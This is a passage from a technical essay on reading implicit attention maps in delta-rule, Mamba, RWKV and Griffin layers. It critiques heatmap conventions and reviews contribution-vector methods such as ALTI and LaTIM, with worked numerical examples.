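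A delta-rule token changes earlier weights by different amounts, depending on how its key overlaps with theirs. Keep the first key at (1, 0) and the query at (0, 1), and vary only the second key:

| Second key | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 | 0.8 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.8 |

The first token's weight disappears or changes sign even though its key and the query stay the same. So we can't interpret a weight in the value map as the similarity between two tokens, and the map no longer splits into a table of query-key products and a table of decays.

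*The Query Knows What to Forget* (Gupta, Das and Gupta, 2026) shows that an edit along a key cannot change what the state returns for a query orthogonal to that key. In the backward sweep, a token whose key is orthogonal to the carried query has zero weight and leaves the earlier weights unchanged, apart from the decay. Tokens further to the right may already have changed the carried query's direction, so a token whose key is orthogonal to the original query can still affect the weights.

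### Write strengths above 1

If $k_m$ has length one, $M_m$ multiplies the component of the carried query along $k_m$ by $\alpha_m(1-\beta_m)$. This removes the component when $\beta_m = 1$ and reverses its sign when $\beta_m$ is between 1 and 2.

Yang and colleagues note in the Gated DeltaNet paper that such write strengths let DeltaNet track changing states. For example, to model a light switch, one token stores a value, and each later "press" token has the same key, a value of zero and a write strength of 2. Without decay, every press reverses the sign of the stored value, so the sign shows whether the number of presses is even or odd. In the value map, the first token's weight alternates between 1 and −1.

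Write strengths above 1 can also give a value a negative weight even when the query matches its key exactly. If the same key is written twice, with strengths of 1 and then 1.5, a query that matches it exactly gives the first value a weight of −0.5 and the second a weight of 1.5. With strengths up to 1 and no decay, the same query would never give the first value a negative weight.

### Finer gates

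In KDA, the step matrix becomes $M_t = D_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$, where the diagonal matrix $D_t$ holds a separate decay for each key coordinate. The backward sweep hardly changes. It first subtracts the part along the key and then multiplies each coordinate by its own decay.

But a repeated key no longer erases the first token's entry for every query. Suppose both tokens have the key (0.6, 0.8) and a write strength of 1, and the second token's decays are 1 and 0.5. For the query (0, 1), the subtraction leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which is orthogonal to the key. The decay changes this to (−0.48, 0.18), so the first token gets a weight of −0.144, whereas in Gated DeltaNet it would get zero. If the query equals the key, the weight is zero in both layers.

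Several designs from 2026 also refine the write strength, which in KDA is a single number that controls both erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) splits it into an erase gate $b_t$, with one entry per key coordinate, and a write gate $w_t$, with one entry per value coordinate. If both gates equal the same scalar, the layer reduces to KDA, and if the decays are also equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the write strength one entry per coordinate and multiplies both the key and the value by its square root. A second version, FG²-GDN+, uses separate entries for keys and values, though the key-side entries still affect both erasing and writing.

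The same sweep gives one number per token pair in all of these layers if we treat the gated value as the value. In the table, $p$ is the carried query and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

| Layer | Step matrix $M_t$ | Weight of token $j$ | Vector it multiplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ | $\beta_j k_j^\top p$ | $v_j$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | $\beta_j k_j^\top p$ | $v_j$ |
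| KDA | $D_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | $\beta_j k_j^\top p$ | $v_j$ |
| FG²-GDN | $D_t(I - \tilde k_t \tilde k_t^\top)$, with $\tilde k_t = \sqrt{\beta_t}\odot k_t$ | $\tilde k_j^\top p$ | $\sqrt{\beta_j}\odot v_j$ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $D_t\big(I - (b_t\odot k_t)k_t^\top\big)$ | $k_j^\top p$ | $w_j \odot v_j$ |

In Gated DeltaNet-2, if the weights apply to the original value, a token's weight differs between value coordinates. For example, with a shared weight of 0.8 and a write gate of (1, 0.1), the token's weight is 0.8 for the first coordinate and 0.08 for the second. A head with 128 value coordinates therefore has 128 maps, which differ by a scale factor on each column. Using the gated value is more convenient, but a token with closed write gates can then have a large weight and contribute almost nothing.

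Separate gates also allow edits that a single scalar cannot. With $b_t = 0$ the layer adds a value without erasing anything, as plain linear attention does, and with $w_t = 0$ it erases without writing. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also support erase gates up to 2 but keep the write gate at or below 1, so a token can reverse the sign of old content without writing its own value at double strength.

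It isn't settled how much the extra gates help. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their layer outperformed KDA, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3 overall at 1.3 billion parameters. Cerruti and colleagues found that KDA reached the lowest loss in a comparison at 350 million parameters that included Gated DeltaNet-2. Sun and colleagues trained each configuration once. Their FG²-GDN+ had the best overall long-text scores, but it scored 21.2 on a variable-tracking task at 4,000 tokens, against 47.1 for the simpler version.

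Gupta and colleagues change the direction of the erasing by adding a term to Gated DeltaNet-2's erase vector. The term is perpendicular to the key and computed from the current token's query. The query therefore enters the step matrix and affects the rows of all later tokens in the map, whereas in the other layers here it affects only its own token's row. On a passkey test at 16,000 tokens, eight times the training length, accuracy rose from 21.8 to 39.8 per cent in one training run and from 21.2 to 59.8 per cent in another. The models had only 340 million parameters, but in both runs a control with a fixed random direction did worse than the query at every length beyond the training length.

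RWKV-7 belongs to the same wider group. According to Sun and colleagues, it erases with two vectors that need not match, where DeltaNet uses the key for both. For a general layer of this type, in which the write has a vector $c_t$ of its own, we can write

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(D_t - b_t a_t^\top) + v_t c_t^\top,$$

where $b_t$ is now any vector rather than a gate. The sweep then needs two dot products per token. The product $c_j^\top p$ is the weight, and $a_j^\top p$ determines how much of $b_j$ to subtract from the decayed query. If the write direction differs from the erase direction, a token can write along a key without clearing what that key held before.

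### Few published maps

Published maps of trained delta-rule layers seem to be rare, although the algebra is simple. The block formulas of Zimerman and colleagues cover only layers that scale each state coordinate separately, whereas the delta rule's $k_t k_t^\top$ term mixes coordinates. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) breaks down token interactions in copying, translation and retrieval tasks, but only for Mamba models. The DeltaNet paper suggests studying the map but doesn't show one.

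Researchers have therefore learned about these layers in large models mostly through other methods. For example, Zeng and colleagues silenced and replaced the layers' outputs in their dictionary experiment on Qwen3.5-9B. Liang and colleagues trace scores back through the same model's Gated DeltaNet layers, but their method returns one score per input token and no map of any layer.

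## Why the habits of reading transformer heatmaps fail

Since 2019, researchers have disputed the idea that dark cells in a transformer's softmax attention heatmap mark the words that mattered. Anyone who draws an implicit map will probably interpret its dark cells this way too, but the same objections apply, and implicit maps also lack several properties that softmax guarantees.

### The dispute over softmax attention

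The first experiments are now dated because they used text classifiers built on LSTMs or similar encoders instead of transformers. A typical classifier had a single attention layer near the end, which gave one row of weights over the words of a text. Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two tests on such rows in *Attention is not Explanation*.

They first compared the weights with two other measures of importance: the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and the change in the output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between weights and gradients was about 0.44 on film reviews, but only 0.07 and 0.21 for the two topics in a set of newsgroup posts.

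In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace kept the trained classifier fixed and searched for very different attention weights that changed its output by at most 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. But when a classifier had found diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the weights tended to change the output, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

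Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. This changed the predicted class in only 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, although the models usually weighed ten or fewer sentences. Removing a random weight changed it in 2 to 5 per cent, so the largest weight carried some information. But rankings that used gradients predicted the effect of removal better than rankings by weight size did.

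Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the search for alternative attention weights. A classifier computes its attention weights with a component trained alongside the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace bypassed that component by choosing new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

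Some of the tasks barely needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, though it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. If a model does just as well with equal weights, we learn little from finding that other weights give the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the trained attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention from the original. This suggests that the trained weights capture something about the importance of words. On the anaemia task, however, the deliberately different weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

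I would put the outcome roughly like this: large softmax weights are a noisy sign of importance, and how noisy depends on the task.

 

More recent work on language models has found similar results. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a certain word and compared the runs that obeyed with those that failed. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an attention weight of 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention in a model's context, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. That comparison covers only 36 matched cases and one layer, the last with full attention.

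An explanation can also be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful to what the model computes (*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, 2021). In *LLMs Explain't*, a post-mortem of their own attempts to explain transformers, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the heatmaps still looked linguistically structured. They also found that by the middle layers a token's vector had little resemblance to its original embedding, though such a vector can still carry information about its token. They give no numbers for either finding, so the paper is a good warning against judging maps by eye but doesn't measure how often they mislead.

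### What softmax guarantees and recurrent layers do not

People reading a heatmap usually assume that weights are never negative, that each row sums to one, that a layer has only a few maps, that column $j$ represents only token $j$, and that a large weight means a large effect. Softmax guarantees the first two. The table shows whether the first three hold in other layers.

| Layer | Core: signs | Core: row sum | Whole block: signs | Whole block: row sum | Maps per layer |
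| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax attention | Positive | 1 | Positive | 1 | One per head |
| Normalised linear attention | Non-negative if $\phi$ is | 1 | Same as core | 1 | One per head |
| RWKV-4 | Positive | 1 | Positive | Equal to the output gate, below 1 | One per channel |
| Griffin | Non-negative | Not fixed | Either sign | Not fixed | One per channel |
| Mamba-1 | Either sign | Not fixed | Either sign | Not fixed | One per channel |
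| Mamba-2 | Either sign | Not fixed | Either sign | Not fixed | One per head in the core, one per channel for the block |
| Gated DeltaNet | Either sign | Not fixed | Either sign | Not fixed | One per head in the core, one per channel for the block |

The entries for softmax and normalised linear attention assume a layer with no output gate or convolution. Normalised linear attention keeps the denominator that many modern versions omit. The RWKV-4 entries leave out the token shift on the values, as Zimerman and colleagues do. The Gated DeltaNet entries refer to the value map.

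### Signs and sizes

In a Mamba-1 channel, a token with a negative weight can still raise the output, because the input can also be negative. For example, a weight of −1 on an input of −2 raises the output by 2.

The overall sign and scale of a Mamba-1 map are conventions. Suppose we negate the block's output projection, the projection that produces $C$, and the learned coefficient that multiplies the current input before the layer adds it to the recurrence's output. The model still computes exactly the same function, but every weight in the layer's maps changes sign. Halving the output projection and doubling the other two also preserves the function, but doubles every weight in the maps. Relative signs and sizes within a map still matter, since similar inputs with opposite weights partly cancel. But a weight of 0.45 in one model is not necessarily stronger than a weight of 0.2 in another.

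Reading weights as percentages makes no sense without a fixed row sum. In the earlier example row (0.45, 1.8, −1), changing only the last weight to −2.2 would raise the first token's "share" from 36 to 900 per cent.

Non-negative weights don't solve this problem. In Griffin's core, the squares of the weights in a row, not the weights themselves, sum to at most one. In a channel with a constant decay of 0.9 and a fully open input gate, the largest weight is 0.44 and the row sum approaches 4.4 in a long text. With a decay of 0.999, the largest weight is 0.045, but the row sum approaches 45. Someone looking for dark cells would miss the second channel, although it carries far more of the distant text.

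Serrano and Smith's test also depends on row sums. After removing weights, they rescaled the rest so that the layer's output would not shrink in a way that never occurred in training. If we remove 1.8 from the example row, the other two weights sum to −0.55. Rescaling them to the original total of 1.25 gives about (−1.02, 2.27), which reverses both signs.

### Many maps and blended columns

A large number of maps makes it easy to find a pattern by chance. The 130-million-parameter Mamba has 36,864 maps for each text. If one map in a thousand happens to link a pronoun to the right noun, a search will find about 37 such maps. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 maps, and the same search would probably find none.

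Averaging the maps avoids this search but can hide tokens that the channels use. If one channel has a weight of 0.8 and another has −0.8, the average is zero, although both channels use the token. Averaging absolute values keeps the token visible but hides any cancellation.

Even in softmax models, the columns of a heatmap are harder to interpret than they look. Jain and Wallace found that the average agreement between attention weights and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across datasets with an LSTM encoder, and from 0.50 to 0.79 with an encoder that processes each word separately. A likely reason is that the LSTM had already mixed information across words before the attention layer weighed them.

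Earlier layers in recurrent language models also mix information across tokens. The whole-block matrix accounts for the mixing by its own block's short convolution, but not for the mixing in earlier layers.

Position also affects the columns. Ali and colleagues averaged Vision Mamba's maps over a whole test set and found that image patches near the classification token, which the model uses to classify the image, influenced that token most. A bright column near the receiving token may therefore reflect distance more than content.

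The weights in an implicit attention map can misrepresent how much each token affects the output. In an unnormalised row, the weights need not sum to one, so they can all be large at once. The vectors they multiply also differ in length, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little. The map treats gates as fixed coefficients, so a token that erased the state can have a weight of zero.

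### Reading attention as a Markov chain

Some methods only work if the rows are non-negative and sum to one. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) treats each softmax weight in a vision transformer as the probability of moving from one token to another. Following the chain for several steps captures indirect links. If token 4 gives most of its weight to token 0, and token 0 gives most of its weight to token 3, then token 4 is indirectly linked to token 3. The chain eventually settles into a fixed distribution over tokens, called TokenRank, which the paper uses to measure each token's overall importance. Erel and colleagues report that multi-step maps improve image segmentation.

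The row (0.45, 1.8, −1) cannot be a set of probabilities. Taking absolute values and dividing by their sum gives the valid row (0.14, 0.55, 0.31), but the chain no longer describes the layer's weights. Two indirect paths with strengths of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel in the original matrix but add up after taking absolute values.

Attention rollout accounts for skip connections by adding the identity matrix to a softmax map and halving the result. Erel and colleagues also show that this step leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. In the example row, adding the identity changes the last weight, which is the token's weight on itself, from −1 to 0.

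RWKV-4's core rows do meet the formal conditions, but any causal model presents a second obstacle. The first token can only receive from itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0, …), and a chain that reaches it never leaves. TokenRank would then put all the importance on the first token, regardless of the text. Erel and colleagues adapt a correction from Google's PageRank that adds a small chance of jumping to a random token. With this correction, the first token no longer gets all the importance, but early tokens keep an advantage unrelated to their content.

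### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that has a large weight in many rows although it contributes little to the content. The usual explanation is that softmax makes each row sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and that placing the weight on a token with a short value vector changes the output little.

This explanation doesn't carry over to layers without a denominator. In Mamba-2, if the query is nearly orthogonal to all the keys, every weight in the row is close to zero, and the output gate can also suppress the row. A bright first column might instead come from a large step size at the first token followed by decay factors close to one. Recurrent layers may still develop something like a sink, but showing this would require separate measurements.

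RWKV-4 is an intermediate case. The weights in each row of its core map must sum to one, but its output gate can then shrink the result. It also has no queries, so a receiving token cannot direct its weight to a sink when nothing else matches. Its fixed decay reduces the first token's weight as distance grows. In a hybrid model, we can therefore infer little about the recurrent layers from a sink in the softmax layers.

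### How the drawing changes the map

The best-known pictures of implicit maps use different processing for transformers and recurrent models. Ali and colleagues and Zimerman and colleagues both apply softmax to each transformer row. For the recurrent models, they take absolute values and apply min-max scaling, which sets the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. The softmax is presumably the ordinary one inside the attention layer. If so, the transformer panels show the weights that the model uses, while the recurrent panels show transformed weights.

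The example row shows how much the choice matters. For scaling over the whole map, suppose the largest absolute weight in the map is 1.8 and the smallest is 0, from the empty upper half.

| Treatment | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 0.45 | 1.8 | −1 |
| Softmax of the row | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Absolute values, scaled over the whole map | 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 |
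| Absolute values, scaled within the row | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

The third token is the faintest after softmax and the second brightest after min-max scaling, and neither shows that its weight is negative. Because min-max scaling is applied within the row, it also makes the first token vanish, although that token's weight is 0.45.

Min-max scaling also hides a map's overall strength, so a map whose largest weight is 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose largest weight is 10. Ali and colleagues mention a related effect in their figure, where some columns look diffuse and seem to lack their diagonal element, and explain that these columns have little activity in practice. Without that explanation, a reader could easily mistake such a column for an attention sink.

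Ali and colleagues conclude that the maps of Mamba and transformers "appear to be similar", and Zimerman and colleagues extend the claim to RWKV and Griffin. The heatmaps show where the largest absolute weights lie, but they can't be used to compare signs, row sums or absolute strength, because the scaling removes them. In both kinds of model, links between distant tokens become more visible in deeper layers, and the maps of image models have bands that match the rows of the input image.

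Even this is fairly weak evidence, because the comparison is visual and covers only the first 64 tokens in one paper and 32-token prompts in the other. Any causal layer with decay will tend to have strong weights near the diagonal, even one with a fixed filter that ignores the text. Zimerman and colleagues also report that RWKV's maps have distinct horizontal tiles, while Mamba's look more continuous. An output gate that scales whole rows could produce such tiles, though they do not test this.

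### An applied case: protein docking

PUMBA is an example of researchers taking these habits into another field. Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) introduced the model in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* to judge whether a proposed fit between two proteins resembles the real complex. It converts the two surfaces into images of properties such as charge and hydropathy (how strongly a region repels or attracts water). An earlier model, PIsToN, processed these images with a vision transformer, while PUMBA uses Vision Mamba. PUMBA matches or beats PIsToN on most of the reported measures, but these evaluate its predictions, not its attention maps.

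To explain a prediction, Shirali and Narasimhan follow the 2024 method of Ali and colleagues and average the maps over all heads and layers. They then highlight pixels by their z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations. In their one example, a protein complex, both models gave the most attention to hydropathy, and the highlighted parts of the protein were mostly hydrophobic. Shirali and Narasimhan take this as confirmation that the model's attention is correct.

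The paper gives its threshold as a z-score of at least −1.96, which would highlight 97.5 per cent of the pixels if the scores followed a normal distribution. The intended threshold is probably +1.96, which would highlight 2.5 per cent. Even that threshold only picks out the highest values in a map, however weak the map is, and the paper's p-value does not test whether those pixels affected the prediction. The paper also doesn't say whether it took absolute values before averaging, so positive and negative weights may have cancelled out.

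Position is a more serious problem. PUMBA inserts its classification token in the middle of the sequence, and each image is centred on the point where the proteins interact. This puts patches near the middle of the image close to the classification token, where Ali and colleagues found the strongest influence on average. The map could highlight the centre of the interface for this reason alone. Two checks could rule this out: subtracting the average map over many complexes, including wrong ones, and comparing the share of hydrophobic residues in the highlighted area with their share in the whole patch. Shirali and Narasimhan report neither, and they don't test whether removing the highlighted pixels changes the score.

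### Rules for drawing an implicit map

Most of these problems are avoidable if the figure and its caption follow a few rules:

- State whether the map shows the core or the whole block, and which vectors the weights multiply. For delta-rule layers, say whether it is a value map or a correction map.
- Keep the signs, with two colours that meet at zero.
- Use one colour scale for all the maps from the same layer and print its limits. If weak maps need their own scale, give the largest absolute weight beside each one.
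- Give the row sums, and don't convert weights to percentages unless the rows are non-negative and sum to one.
- Apply the same treatment to every model in a comparison. Min-max scaling of absolute values works on softmax weights too.
- Explain how you chose the maps and how many you looked at. If you average them, show the average of the signed weights and the average of the absolute weights separately.
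- Show the average map over many unrelated texts of the same length next to the map of interest, so that readers can see which patterns come from position alone.

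## Contribution vectors in place of weights

An implicit attention map shows each token's weight but not the input it multiplies. In the example row (0.45, 1.8, −1), the second token has the largest weight. But the inputs are 10, 1 and 2, so the products are 4.5, 1.8 and −2, and the first token contributes most to the output.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured each token's contribution in BERT by multiplying its softmax weight by the length of the vector the weight applies to, taken after the value and output projections. BERT's separator token had large weights but short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.25 for commas and full stops, so these tokens added much less to the output than a heatmap of the weights suggests. This may explain an earlier finding that changing the separator's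 weights did not affect BERT's predictions.

For other tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and vector length within a head typically varied by about 22 per cent around its mean. Weights are therefore a fair first guide to ordinary words in BERT, but they overstate the contribution of common words, which had shorter vectors than rare words (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length) but nearly the same weights. These figures apply only to BERT, and vector lengths in recurrent layers could vary more or less.

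### One vector for each pair of tokens

The contribution vector $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of token $i$'s output vector that comes from token $j$. From here on, $x_j$ is the whole vector that token $j$ brings to the layer, and the contributions sum to the layer's output:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} T_i(x_j).$$

In a softmax layer, $T_i(x_j) = \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, W^h_o W^h_v\, x_j$, where $h$ indexes the heads and $W_v$ and $W_o$ are the value and output projections. Biases don't come from any token, so the published methods leave them out of the contributions.

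Using contribution vectors removes several of the difficulties with implicit maps. The 130-million-parameter Mamba has 24 layers, so it gives 24 tables of contributions for a text instead of 36,864 maps. The arbitrary sign and scale of Mamba-1's weights cancel because the contribution includes the output projection. It also no longer matters whether we count Griffin's input gate as part of the weight or the value, since the product of the two is the same. The gates are still frozen, though, so a token that erases the state can have a contribution of zero.

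Storing a vector for every pair of tokens takes a lot of memory. For 1,024 tokens and vectors of 1,024 coordinates, one layer's contributions fill about 2.1 GB in 32-bit numbers. In practice, one computes each vector, reduces it to a score and discards it.

### Turning vectors into scores

The simplest score is the vector's length, or norm. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) gives two reasons why length alone can mislead. The norm ignores direction, so a long vector scores high even if it points away from the output. Computing the norm also squares each coordinate, so the few coordinates with unusually large values in trained transformers dominate the result.

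Their alternative, ALTI, measures how much closer a contribution comes to the output than a vector of zeros would:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (1, 2), so the output is their sum, (2, 2).

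| | Contribution | Length | Distance to output | ALTI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Token 2 | (−2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Token 3 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 | 0.75 |

The zero vector is at distance 4 from the output. Token 3's contribution vector is 3 closer to the output than the zero vector is, and token 1's is 1 closer. Token 2's is further away than the zero vector, so token 2 scores zero. Ranking the tokens by the length of their contribution vectors would put token 1 first instead of token 3.

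ALTI scores are never negative and each row sums to one, so we can read them as shares, like softmax weights. However, they don't show when a token opposes the output. Token 2 halved the first coordinate, from 4 to 2, but its score is zero. A contribution can also be too large to get a positive score. If one token contributes exactly twice the output and another subtracts the excess, both score zero and the formula divides by zero. This can happen in any layer, but the signed weights of most recurrent layers easily produce large opposing contributions.

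There is good evidence for ALTI in transformers. Ferrando and colleagues combined its scores across layers and removed the highest-scoring words from the input of three BERT-type models. On all four datasets, ALTI predicted the effect on the model's output better than the gradient methods they tested. Its advantage was small for short sentences and clear for long reviews.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) introduces a third score, ALTI-Logit, which concerns a particular predicted word. A language model computes a number called a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and the word with the highest logit is its top prediction. To obtain that number, the model multiplies its final vector by a vector $U_w$ that belongs to the word $w$. ALTI-Logit multiplies each contribution by $U_w$ too, then uses the ALTI scores $R$ from the layers below to pass the result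 back to the input tokens:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{\text{layers } l}\ \sum_m \big(U_w^\top T^{(l)}_i(x_m)\big)\, R^{(l-1)}_{mj}.$$

If $U_w$ is (0, 1) in the three-token example, the contributions to the logit are 0, 0 and 2. Token 1 has the longest vector but no direct effect on this word. Contributions can also be negative, so ALTI-Logit can show that a token lowered the word's logit.

### Splitting a Mamba block

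*LaTIM* extends these scores to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. It starts from the unrolled recurrence, whose core weights we called $\hat\alpha$. For a whole layer, $\hat\alpha_{is}$ is a vector with one weight per channel. We also include in $\hat\alpha_{ii}$ the learned coefficient that scales the current input before the block adds it to the recurrence's output.

The convolution is the first obstacle, because it makes each column of the core map describe a blend of tokens. LaTIM regroups the terms so that everything that came from token $j$ ends up together. If $z_j = W_x x_j$ is the output of the input projection and $f_0$ to $f_3$ are the filter's weights, the part of the recurrence's output that comes from token $j$ is

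$$c_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{r=0}^{3} \hat\alpha_{i,\,j+r} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(f_r \odot z_j),$$

where positions after $i$ drop out.

The other steps don't mix tokens. LaTIM multiplies the result by the recorded output gate $w_i$ and applies the output projection. For Mamba-2 it also applies the normalisation $n_i$, whose divisor it holds at the value recorded for the complete output:

$$T_i(x_j) = W_o\,\big(n_i \odot w_i \odot c_{i\leftarrow j}\big).$$

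In Mamba-1, the factor $n_i$ is absent.

The paper's formula for the regrouping has shifted indices. Its pieces for token $j$ contain the inputs of earlier tokens, and its weights start one position too late, at $j+1$. It also omits the convolution's bias, which belongs to index 0 of a sum that starts at 1. These are probably notation errors, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will assign contributions to the wrong tokens.

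LaTIM's contributions for Mamba also leave out the residual connection, which adds the token's old vector to the block's output. The original ALTI includes it. LaTIM therefore shows which tokens contributed to the change a block makes, but not how large that change is compared with the old vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues for analyzing the whole layer because the parts outside attention can strongly affect how information mixes.

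### The activation does not split

The real block applies the activation to the sum of the four convolution terms. LaTIM applies it to each term separately, which introduces an error because SiLU is nonlinear. The error is largest when terms cancel. If two tokens contribute 3 and −3, the block computes SiLU(0) = 0, but LaTIM's separate values, 2.86 and −0.14, sum to 2.72.

Pitorro and Treviso also tried first- to third-order Taylor approximations and found that plain SiLU gave the smallest error. They conclude that an exact split requires a model without the activation.

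But the whole-block matrix already gives an exact split for the original model, because it freezes the activation's factor $\sigma(u)$ at its recorded value. In the example, the frozen factor is 0.5 and the two tokens contribute 1.5 and −1.5, which sum to the correct total of zero. LaTIM already treats Mamba-2's normalisation this way, so it could do the same for the activation, which would leave only the bias unassigned.

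LaTIM's version has the advantage that each token's term doesn't depend on its neighbours, whereas with the frozen factor, the −3 lowers the multiplier for the 3 from 0.95 to 0.5. But a split that adds up to the real output is easier to check, and the paper did not test this one.

### Copying

In the first experiment, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models of 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. A map of this task should show a diagonal line that links each copied token to its original. They scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if the cells on this diagonal all rank above the others.

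| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Attribution method of Ali and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | Not defined |
| LaTIM, length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The existing method MambaLRP traces a prediction back through all layers, and the method in the second row builds on implicit attention. All three LaTIM scores beat these baselines. The gain is large for Mamba-2 and modest for Mamba-1, and a different LaTIM score is best for each model.

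*LaTIM* calls this a faithfulness evaluation, but the reference describes the task, not what the model computes. A model can copy a token in several hops across layers, in which case a faithful map of a single layer would not show the diagonal. The reference also depends partly on the maps, because the paper counts three diagonals as correct on the grounds that the heatmaps showed links slightly off the diagonal. Pitorro and Treviso took the heatmaps from the layer where they had observed that each model learned to copy (the fourth in Mamba-1, the third in Mamba-2).

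Pitorro and Treviso's models may also be unusually easy to map, because one layer was given a special initialisation, inspired by attention patterns, that helps Mamba learn to recall. Ordinary pretrained models don't have this initialisation.

In methods like ALTI-Logit, the contributions sum to the logit, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. But in LaTIM's ALTI-Logit heatmap for one Mamba-1 copying example, the scores run to about 1.4 billion on the colour scale, and all have the same sign. They can't cancel out, so their sum would be far larger than any ordinary logit. These scores are therefore not shares of a logit, though their ranking of tokens may still be useful.

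### Translation

Word alignment, the task of matching each translated word to its source word, is a harder test. Kobayashi and colleagues had already found that vector lengths gave cleaner alignments than weights in a German-to-English transformer. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned pretrained Mamba models to translate and compared the maps with reference alignments. The table gives the alignment error rate for German to English on one standard reference set, where 0 is perfect agreement.

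| Method | Layers | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-1, 370M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 370M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit attention | Best one | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Attribution method of Ali and colleagues | Best one | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| LaTIM, length | Best one | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | Best one | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | All | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
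| MambaLRP | All | 0.50 | 0.47 | Not defined | Not defined |

For Mamba-1, LaTIM's length score has roughly half the error of implicit attention. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both methods use their best layer. On French to English, the error was as low as 0.35 for the smaller Mamba-2. The French-to-English references came from an automatic aligner, so those figures measure agreement with another model.

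LaTIM does less well against MambaLRP, which beats LaTIM's whole-model variant, ALTI-Logit, in all six comparisons on Mamba-1. LaTIM's length score beats MambaLRP, but only by 0.03 or 0.04 on this reference set, and it had the advantage of a choice among 24 or 48 layers. The paper doesn't mention using a separate set of sentences to choose the layer. The gap is much wider on the automatically aligned sets (0.47 against 0.65 for the smaller model on German), so layer selection probably doesn't account for all of it.

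LaTIM adds the convolution, the gate, the output projection and the contribution vectors to implicit attention all at once, so it is also hard to tell which of them helps. The convolution may matter a lot, as it did in the object-outline test of Zimerman and colleagues. The way the baseline combines channels may also weaken it. The colour scale of its Mamba-1 heatmap extends both above and below zero, which suggests that channels with opposite weights can cancel. A comparison with the whole-block matrix would have separated these effects, but the paper does not include one.

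### Removing the activation

Pitorro and Treviso then checked how much the approximation degrades the results. They continued pretraining the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 on about a billion tokens while gradually replacing the activation, and fine-tuned the resulting model for translation. The error in the table is the average difference between the layer's real output and the sum of LaTIM's contributions. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, where higher is better.

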